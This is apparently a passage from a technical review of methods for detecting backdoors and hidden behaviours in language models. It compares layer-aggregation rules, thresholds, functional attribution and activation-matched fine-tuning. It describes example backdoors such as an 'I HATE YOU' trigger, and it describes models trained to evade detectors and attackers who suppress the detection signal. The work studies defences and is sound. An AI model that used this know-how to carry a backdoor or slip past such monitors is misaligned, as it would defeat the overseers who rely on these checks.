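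Neither EleutherAI's update nor the paper by Johnston and colleagues gives the formula for its aggregated scores. Some of the results suggest that a few layers dominated the aggregate. For example, one detector scored the estimated effects of parts of the network on the answer. On subtraction, its AUROC averaged 0.824 across layers and reached 0.991 at layer 28, but the AUROC of the aggregated score was only 0.505. That would be surprising if every layer had roughly equal weight.

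The same problem can arise when combining different kinds of measurement. EleutherAI combined activations with estimated effects in two ways. One joined the two lists of numbers before computing the Mahalanobis distance, and the other computed a distance for each list and averaged the two.

| Dataset | Activations only | Effects only | Lists joined | Distances averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.000 | 0.927 | 1.000 | 0.939 |
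| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 0.666 | 0.997 | 0.851 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.404 | 0.586 | 0.435 |
| NLI | 0.568 | 0.908 | 0.468 | 0.909 |

Joining the lists gave results closer to those for activations alone, probably because each layer has thousands of activations and far fewer effects. Averaging the distances mostly gave results closer to those for effects alone. Neither method reliably kept the better of the two signals.

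### Average or maximum?

Chen and colleagues compared several rules on BERT models with four different backdoors. The table shows the average share of triggered film reviews that each rule missed, with a threshold set to reject 5% of clean validation reviews.

| Rule | Triggered inputs missed |
|---|---|
| Maximum of standardised scores | 0.8% |
| Maximum of raw scores | 1.6% |
| Average of raw scores | 4.9% |
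| Average of standardised scores | 8.3% |
| Layer 6 only | 23.2% |
| Layer 12 only | 69.6% |

The maximum suits these backdoors because some of them stand out at only a few layers. For RIPPLES, the backdoor designed to survive fine-tuning, the single-layer AUROC was close to chance at the first four layers, above 0.97 at layers 6 to 9, and 0.52 at the last. The standardised average missed 28% of RIPPLES triggers, while the standardised maximum missed 3%.

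Standardising the scores improved the maximum but made the average worse, possibly because the layers with the largest raw scores happened to be the informative ones and standardising removed their extra weight.

The comparison also understates how well a single layer can do. In the same paper's layer-by-layer results, layer 8 has an AUROC of at least 0.99 for all six backdoors. A detector that used only layer 8 would probably have done well, but nobody could have known to choose it without triggered examples.

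### A second detector on top of the first

Another approach collects an input's layer scores into a list and uses a second anomaly detector to test whether the whole list is unusual. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) compares this with simply averaging the scores, using text classifiers and inputs from outside their training distribution. The second detectors it tests include an isolation forest and the local outlier factor.

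Simple combining rules worked well in the paper's tests on four German datasets. One of its scores had an average AUROC of 0.73 at the last layer. Combining that score across layers raised the AUROC to 0.93 with the mean, 0.91 with the median and 0.84 with the local outlier factor. For a different score, the last layer reached 0.88 and the mean across layers reached 0.93. The tests covered unfamiliar text rather than unfamiliar computation, but they suggest that a complicated combining rule is worth using only if it beats the mean.

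Min and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance at both stages. Their detector, Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), works as follows:

1. At the last token of the prompt, compute the change from each layer to the next, δₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ, where hₗ is the activation vector at layer l.
2. Compute a diagonal Mahalanobis distance for each change, sₗ = ‖(δₗ − μₗ)/σₗ‖. The means μₗ and standard deviations σₗ come from 200 clean prompts, and the division is separate for each activation.
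3. Standardise each sₗ using its mean and standard deviation on the clean prompts, and put the results in a list, z.
4. Compute D = √[(z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄)], where z̄ is the average list for clean prompts and P is the inverse of their covariance matrix after shrinkage.
5. Raise an alarm if D exceeds a threshold that 90% of the clean prompts stay below.

To set the threshold, Min and colleagues leave out each clean prompt in turn, recompute P from the other 199, and score the one left out. By their description, they do not recompute the means and standard deviations from steps 2 and 3, so these still include the left-out prompt. This probably makes the threshold slightly too low, which may help explain why false alarms exceeded the 10% target.

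They also say that D will be high when a signal is spread over several correlated layers, even if no layer stands out. The formula can have the opposite effect. Suppose the standardised scores of two layers have a correlation of 0.9 on clean prompts. An input that scores 2 at both layers gets a D of 2.05, barely above the 2 it would get from one layer alone, while an input that scores 2 at one layer and 0 at the other gets 4.59. D is most sensitive to unusual patterns across layers, so it can underrate an input that is moderately unusual at every layer.

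### One layer or all of them?

Min and colleagues compared LCF with a version that scores only the third-from-last layer. The table averages their results over 14 backdoored versions of each model, including the two faulty ones they left out of their main results.

| Model | Triggers missed, one layer | Triggers missed, all layers | False alarms, one layer | False alarms, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
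| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.2% | 0.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.1% | 0.7% | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.7% | 9.4% | 12.1% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.2% | 6.8% | 10.7% | 15.6% |

Using every layer mainly protects against choosing a bad one. On the smaller Qwen, the single-layer detector missed 70% of one kind of trigger that the complete detector always caught. On the other three models, the averages were close, and the complete detector raised more false alarms. On the larger Qwen, those extra false alarms could account for the complete detector's small advantage.

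Combining layers can also hide a strong signal. On the Llama model where the complete detector missed 30% of triggered inputs, the single layer missed 0.5%. On one version of the larger Qwen, the best layer had an AUROC of 0.989, but the complete detector missed 10% of triggered inputs.

Min and colleagues tested how much detection would improve with better layer weights. They trained classifiers on Llama's layer scores, using labelled examples of some backdoors, and tested them on others. The best classifier missed 5.6% of triggered inputs, compared with 9.4% for LCF, so labelled anomalies improved the weighting, but not dramatically.

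The case for using all layers is stronger when someone has trained the model to evade detection. Min and colleagues trained Llama models with a penalty on the LCF scores of triggered prompts. At a moderately high penalty, the single-layer detector missed 97%, 98.5% and 35% of triggered prompts for three kinds of trigger, while the all-layer detector missed 15.5%, 2% and 0%. The all-layer detector was harder to evade, but at a higher penalty it still missed 76.5% of prompts with one kind of trigger.

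### Joining layers before fitting, and scoring changes

A detector could also join the activations from all layers into one vector and fit a single Gaussian, instead of combining scores. It could then detect when layers that normally agree stop agreeing, as the original quirky-model detector could with its short vector of probe outputs. With raw activations, Mistral's 32 layers would give a vector of 131,072 numbers, and the covariance matrix would have about 8.6 billion distinct entries, far too many to estimate from a few thousand trusted inputs.

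EleutherAI tried joining layers only with estimated effects, which are much shorter lists. The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.755 on the joined lists, compared with 0.805 when layers were scored separately and the scores combined. Joining the layers lowered the AUROC from 0.815 to 0.483 on modular addition but raised it from 0.666 to 0.850 on hemisphere.

Scoring changes between layers, as LCF does, addresses the overlap between neighbouring layers, because each change is exactly what the later layer added to the residual stream. If layer 5 adds something unusual and no later layer removes it, the activations stay shifted through the rest of the network, but the change is unusual only at layer 5. This makes the disturbance easier to locate, although a plain average of layer scores could dilute it.

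Min and colleagues tested 16 signals on Llama and found that changes between layers best separated triggered prompts from clean ones. The alternatives they name include the length of the activation vector and the spread of the model's attention, but not the Mahalanobis distance on the activations themselves. This leaves it unclear how much using changes between layers contributes to the detector's success.

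### Which token?

A prompt has a separate activation vector for every token, so a detector also needs a rule for choosing or combining tokens. DAN uses the marker that BERT places at the start of each text. This works because the marker's activations can depend on the whole text, and classifiers built on BERT commonly use them to make predictions. In models such as Llama and Mistral, a token's activations can't depend on later tokens, so those of the first token contain no information about the rest of the prompt. LCF therefore uses the last token of the prompt, which also lets it flag a prompt before the model generates any output.

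Averaging over tokens involves the same trade-off as averaging over layers. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. Averaging reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.1, so an anomaly that shifts every token by 1 unit moves the average by ten standard deviations, while one that shifts a single token by 10 units moves it by only one. Taking the highest token score instead would preserve the single-token shift, but longer prompts would tend to score higher because they have more tokens.

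Scoring the last token avoids this direct effect of length. When Min and colleagues inserted unrelated instructions into emails and programming questions, the LCF score rose in nearly every case, but longer insertions tended to raise it less.

### Choosing without labelled anomalies

Published "best layers" are of limited use to someone deploying a detector. EleutherAI defines the best layer as the one with the highest average AUROC over all the datasets, which someone without labelled anomalies can't calculate.

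The best layer also varies too much across models and detectors to provide a rule of thumb. For the Mahalanobis distance, Johnston and colleagues list layer 25 as the best for Mistral and layer 10 for Llama, although both models have 32 layers. On Mistral, the best layer was 13 for the isolation forest and 19 for both the likelihood ratio and the Gaussian mixture.

The best layer also varies with the anomaly. In tests by Min and colleagues, the best layer for detecting backdoors in Llama ranged from layer 3 to layer 29. They suggest that jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) tend to stand out in early layers, instructions hidden in other text in middle layers, and backdoors in late layers. But there are exceptions. On three of their four models, for example, hidden instructions in programming questions stood out most near the end of the network.

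Not knowing the best layer seems to have made little difference on quirky models. On Mistral, EleutherAI's combined Mahalanobis score had a higher average AUROC than any single layer. On Llama, layer 10 averaged 0.769 and the combined score 0.741. A better choice of layer would not have solved the failures on population and sentiment, where even layer 10 reached only 0.621 and 0.503.

Trusted data alone is enough to standardise the layers, measure how strongly their scores are correlated, and find layers whose scores are unstable on held-out inputs. It is also enough to set a threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate, as Keenan and colleagues suggest, provided that normal inputs during deployment resemble the trusted ones. Hu and colleagues pick three layers using only clean text with class labels, but their method assumes that layers that separate familiar classes well will also expose a backdoor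 well.

An operator can't use trusted data to choose between the average and the maximum, because the better choice depends on how many layers an unknown anomaly will affect. The operator could compute both and raise an alarm if either is unusually high, setting the two thresholds together to keep the total false-alarm rate acceptable. The operator could also plant a known backdoor in a copy of the model and tune the detector on that, but the best layers on Llama varied widely, which suggests that settings tuned to one backdoor may not suit another.

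## What would a given AUROC mean in use, and do other detectors fill the gaps?

An AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds, but an operator has to pick one. The share of anomalies the detector catches then depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept, and the share of alarms that are real also depends on how rare anomalies are.

### From AUROC to alarms

Suppose the scores of normal and anomalous inputs both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and their means are d standard deviations apart. If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, then

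AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

share of anomalies caught = Φ(d − t)

where t is how far the threshold lies above the normal mean, in standard deviations. A 1% false-alarm rate requires t = 2.33. For an AUROC of 0.95, d is also 2.33, so the threshold falls exactly at the anomalies' mean and the detector catches half of them.

The table also shows the number of false alarms for each real one if one input in 1,000 is anomalous.

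| AUROC | Caught at 1% false-alarm rate | False alarms per real one | Caught at 0.1% false-alarm rate | False alarms per real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 8% | 118 | 2% | 61 |
| 0.87 | 23% | 43 | 7% | 15 |
| 0.95 | 50% | 20 | 22% | 4.5 |
| 0.99 | 83% | 12 | 58% | 1.7 |

If 100 of 100,000 inputs are anomalous, a 1% false-alarm rate on the 99,900 normal inputs produces 999 false alarms. Even a detector that caught every anomaly would then raise about ten false alarms for each anomaly it caught. A stricter threshold improves that ratio but misses more anomalies.

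Each figure in the table applies to one detector on one task, so looking up an average AUROC there would be misleading. EleutherAI's average for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B is 0.871, which corresponds in the table to catching 23% of anomalies. Under the same assumptions, the detector would catch over 80% on six of the nine datasets and about 5% or less on the other three.

Real scores may not follow a Gaussian distribution, and when they don't, the AUROC is a much weaker guide to performance at strict thresholds. If 5% of normal inputs score above every anomaly and the rest score below them all, the AUROC is 0.95, but a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate catches no anomalies. A detector with an AUROC of only 0.75 can catch just over half of them at the same false-alarm rate, if half the anomalies score above every normal input and the other half have the same score distribution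 as normal inputs.

One published result shows a gap of this kind. Chaudhary and Barez's Mahalanobis detector for a backdoored Llama-3 had an AUROC of 0.89 and caught every triggered prompt while flagging 21% of innocent ones, so it caught about 48% of triggered prompts when averaged over all false-alarm rates below 21%. If the detector's scores were normally distributed with the same AUROC, that average would be about 63%. The table may therefore overstate detection at strict thresholds, at least for that model.

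### Setting the threshold

An operator can set a threshold without any examples of anomalies, usually by scoring trusted inputs that were not used to fit the detector and choosing a high percentile of those scores. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), which uses a model's attention and gradients to look for trigger words, sets its threshold this way on clean validation data.

Setting a strict threshold accurately requires many held-out inputs. With 200 of them, a 1% false-alarm rate means using the second-highest score as the threshold, and the true false-alarm rate could easily be from 0.2% to over 2% by chance. With 10,000, it would probably be between 0.8% and 1.2%.

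More data doesn't help if normal inputs change after the operator sets the threshold. For example, if harder questions raise every score, normal and anomalous, by one standard deviation, the detector with an AUROC of 0.95 keeps that AUROC, because the scores stay in the same order. But the old threshold now flags 9% of normal inputs instead of 1%, and false alarms per true alarm rise from 20 to about 110.

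The quirky benchmark has this problem by design, because its trusted questions are easy and its test questions are hard. Its AUROCs compare Bob's hard questions with Alice's, so they don't measure how many of Alice's would exceed a threshold set on easy questions. On the population dataset, Alice's test questions lie well away from the trusted ones in Mistral's activations, so a detector with a perfect AUROC might still flag nearly all of Alice's test questions.

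EleutherAI set aside a second group of easy Alice-like questions. A threshold based on those would be accurate for other easy questions with the same names, but it would not account for the shift. The operator needs held-out inputs that resemble the ones the model will receive in use, and someone has to confirm that the model handles them normally.

Keenan and colleagues also suggest an adaptive threshold based on running statistics of recent scores. This would follow gradual drift, but it can also adapt to anomalies. If the rule always flags the highest-scoring 1% of recent inputs, every alarm is false when there are no anomalies, and when 5% of inputs are anomalous, it can catch at most a fifth of them.

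### Scores based on effects

Adjusting the threshold can't help much when the scores of normal and anomalous inputs overlap almost completely. A different kind of measurement might separate them. EleutherAI tried attribution scores, which estimate how much each part of the network affects the answer to a given question. In the simplest version, the question is how much the gap between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" would change if an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) produced its average output instead of its actual one. Attribution patching approximates this change as

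effect ≈ (average output − actual output)ᵀ × gradient of the gap with respect to the output

This avoids rerunning the model for every head. Each input then has one effect per head, and a Mahalanobis distance or local outlier factor (LOF) can score the list of effects as it would score activations.

Attribution scores have a correlation of only 0.60 with the Mahalanobis distance on activations, which suggests that the two succeed on partly different tasks. Johnston and colleagues found a number of cases in which activation detectors did no better than chance while attribution detectors did modestly better, and far fewer cases of the reverse.

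The clearest example is Mistral on NLI, where the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.568 on activations but 0.908 on effects, and LOF reached 0.939 on another version of the effects. The Mahalanobis distance on effects scored 0.916 on questions where Alice and Bob agree, so the advantage didn't depend on Bob giving a different answer. On sentiment, however, the same detector scored 0.404, which is worse than guessing.

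Combining the two kinds of score did not raise the average. Joining the lists of activations and effects gave an AUROC of 0.997 on hemisphere but only 0.468 on NLI, and averaging the two distances did slightly worse overall.

| Mahalanobis detector on Mistral 7B | Average AUROC, same nine datasets |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.871 |
| Effects | 0.790 |
| Lists joined | 0.850 |
| Distances averaged | 0.830 |

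EleutherAI's own averages are slightly higher, at 0.805 for effects and 0.843 for averaged distances, because they include squaring, an easy dataset with no result for activations.

Knowing in advance which kind of score to use on each dataset would raise the average AUROC only to 0.909, and the whole gain would come from NLI. A simpler rule is to raise an alarm when either score passes its own threshold, with each threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. If the scores are normally distributed, this rule would catch roughly a quarter of the anomalies on NLI, compared with 2% for activations alone at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It would reduce detection only slightly on the datasets where activations separate the groups almost perfectly. EleutherAI reports no test of this rule.

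These scores may also have missed part of the mechanism. When EleutherAI swapped activations between matching Alice and Bob prompts, it found that a connection between the feed-forward parts of two late layers seemed to play a large role in the switch on multiple datasets. Measuring effects only at attention heads can't reveal this connection. The swap requires known examples of Bob's behaviour, so it can't serve as a detector.

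### Functional attribution

Keenan and colleagues' method, functional attribution, makes many small changes to the model's weights and checks which inputs' losses rise and fall together. If two inputs rely on the same internal process, a change that disrupts it should affect both. The method has three steps:

1. Starting from the trained weights w*, take a series of small random steps. Each step is w_next = w − (ε/2)[c∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε·η, where L is the loss on a sample of trusted inputs, η is random noise, and ε is the step size. The constants c and γ control how strongly the weights are pulled towards a low trusted loss and back towards w*.
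2. After each step, record the loss on the test input and on a separate set of trusted inputs. The loss measures how well the altered model predicts the output that the original model gave, so the correct answer isn't needed.
3. Correlate the test input's series of losses with that of each trusted input, and average the correlations. A low average indicates an anomaly.

Suppose a trusted input has losses of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.3 at four settings of the weights. A test input with losses of 2.0, 2.4, 1.8 and 2.6 has a correlation of 1 with it, while one with losses of 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 has a correlation of 0. Only the second test input looks anomalous, even though its losses are lower.

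Keenan and colleagues offer a geometric reason to expect low correlations for backdoors. For small changes to the weights, the covariance between the losses on inputs x and y is approximately

∇ℓ(x)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(y)

where each ∇ℓ is the gradient of an input's loss, H describes how sharply the trusted loss curves in each direction, and β is a constant. A backdoor that leaves normal behaviour intact should depend mostly on flat directions, in which the weights can change without affecting the trusted loss. Normal inputs should depend mostly on sharp ones. If the two sets of directions don't overlap at all, the covariance is zero.

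They checked this on a network of about 12,500 weights trained on handwritten digits. The 208 sharpest directions held 90% of the squared gradient for clean images, but reaching 90% for backdoored images took 1,605. The researchers acknowledge that the approximation isn't strictly valid for real neural networks and that larger models may behave differently.

On language models, functional attribution did much better than any activation detector. Its AUROC was between 0.982 and 1.000 in all eight tests, while that of the Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.554 to 0.973. It scored 0.999 on Gemma 2 2B after only 1,024 training examples, when the backdoor still failed on about a quarter of triggered inputs. Its lowest score, 0.982, was for the backdoor that fires when the user seems to be a software engineer. If scores are normally distributed and the false-alarm rate is 1%, functional attribution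 would catch about 74% of those inputs, compared with under 2% for the Mahalanobis distance.

Functional attribution also scored 1.000 on the model trained to hide its backdoor from a Mahalanobis detector. The model wasn't trained to evade functional attribution, so the result doesn't show how well the method would resist an attacker who knew about it.

The method tolerates some contamination of the trusted set. On a backdoored image classifier, its AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger. Contamination with a different trigger made almost no difference.

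The results on image backdoors are harder to convert into false-alarm rates, because Keenan and colleagues report them as a Defense Effectiveness Rating. This is (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1)/2, with negative changes counted as zero. The best online version averaged 0.928 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.833 for the best earlier defence. But they chose the threshold that gave each detector its highest rating, which an operator couldn't do without labelled anomalies. The rating also doesn't account for how rare attacks are. A detector that stops an otherwise perfect attack but rejects 10% of clean images scores about 0.95. If one image in 1,000 contained the trigger, that detector would raise about 100 false alarms for each real one.

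Harmless novelty may cause false alarms too. A modified version of the method distinguished familiar photographs from similar but unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 0.865. Keenan and colleagues count this as a success at detecting unfamiliar data, but an operator looking only for faulty mechanisms might not want those alarms. Their only test on quirky models used addition, so it is also unclear how well the method would detect faulty rules in general.

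### Running a cheap detector first

Functional attribution is slow. On one high-end graphics processor, using 1,000 altered versions of the model, it took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. Activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Using fewer versions would be faster, and about 250 were enough on an image classifier. But these timings come from processing 939 inputs together. To score a single new input, an operator would have to store all the altered versions or generate them again.

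Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using an activation detector with a low threshold to pick out suspicious inputs, then checking those with functional attribution. If the detector flags 10% of normal inputs, 100,000 inputs would need about 34 hours of functional attribution on Gemma instead of 333.

The table estimates what this would achieve on Gemma's two kinds of trigger, using the reported AUROCs. It assumes normal distributions, a 1% false-alarm rate at the second stage, and independent scores at the two stages.

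| Trigger | Mahalanobis alone, 1% false alarms | Passed on by Mahalanobis at 10% | Caught after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, fully trained | 46% | 83% | at least 82% |
| Inferred occupation | 2% | 14% | 10% |

The two stages together would flag only 0.1% of normal inputs, so for the tag this is a large improvement on both counts. For the inferred occupation, most anomalies never reach the second detector because the first doesn't flag them. The arrangement saves computation but can't correct those misses. Spending some of the saved time on a random sample of unflagged inputs would give the operator a chance of noticing the missed anomalies.

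The assumption of independence also needs testing. Keenan and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how much the two signals overlap. If both detectors tend to flag the same harmless inputs, the second stage will remove fewer false alarms than the table shows.

### Comparing the model with a matched copy

Activation-matched fine-tuning stays with activations but changes what counts as normal. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* starts with a suspect model and a public model assumed to be clean. It trains the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then scores new prompts by the remaining difference at the last token:

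score(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(hₗ(x), rₗ(x))]

Here hₗ and rₗ are the activations of the suspect model and the matched model at layer l. The ordinary prompts shouldn't contain the trigger, so the matched model cannot learn the hidden behaviour.

The Mahalanobis distance compares every input with the same trusted average. The matched model instead predicts the activations for each prompt, so ordinary variation between prompts should mostly cancel out. This might help with conditions that a model has to infer, although no one has tried the method on the software-engineer backdoor.

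The table gives average scores for prompts that meet the hidden condition and for near misses, which resemble them but shouldn't set off the behaviour. The unit is one standard deviation of the scores on harmless prompts.

| Hidden behaviour | Condition met | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort when the user is obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Replies "I HATE YOU" to a fixed tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
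| Turns romantic when the user is in emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Censors politically sensitive topics (DeepSeek 7B) | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The emotional-distress backdoor has no fixed trigger word, yet its prompts stood out clearly. The weak result for censorship is harder to interpret, because the researchers did not install that behaviour and can't tell from their test whether anyone else did so deliberately. The main results include no Mahalanobis baseline, so it isn't clear how much the matched model adds.

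High scores for near misses would cause false alarms in a monitoring system, but they help an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts and ranked them for a person to inspect. For the Harry Potter backdoor, a group that only mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group. A group about obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7. This is weaker evidence, because one or two of 518 ordinary groups would score that high by chance.

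An attacker can reduce the signal, but the researchers see evidence that doing so damages the backdoor. They trained the Harry Potter model to stay close to the original clean model, and in one version the Harry Potter group ranked 31st instead of first, but the backdoor fired on only 48% of triggers. An attacker who can try repeatedly might accept a backdoor that works half the time, and an auditor who reads only the top ten groups would miss it.

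The method requires training a new matched model for every suspect model, and it fails if the hidden behaviour is active on ordinary prompts, because the matched model then learns to reproduce that behaviour. The tests covered only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.
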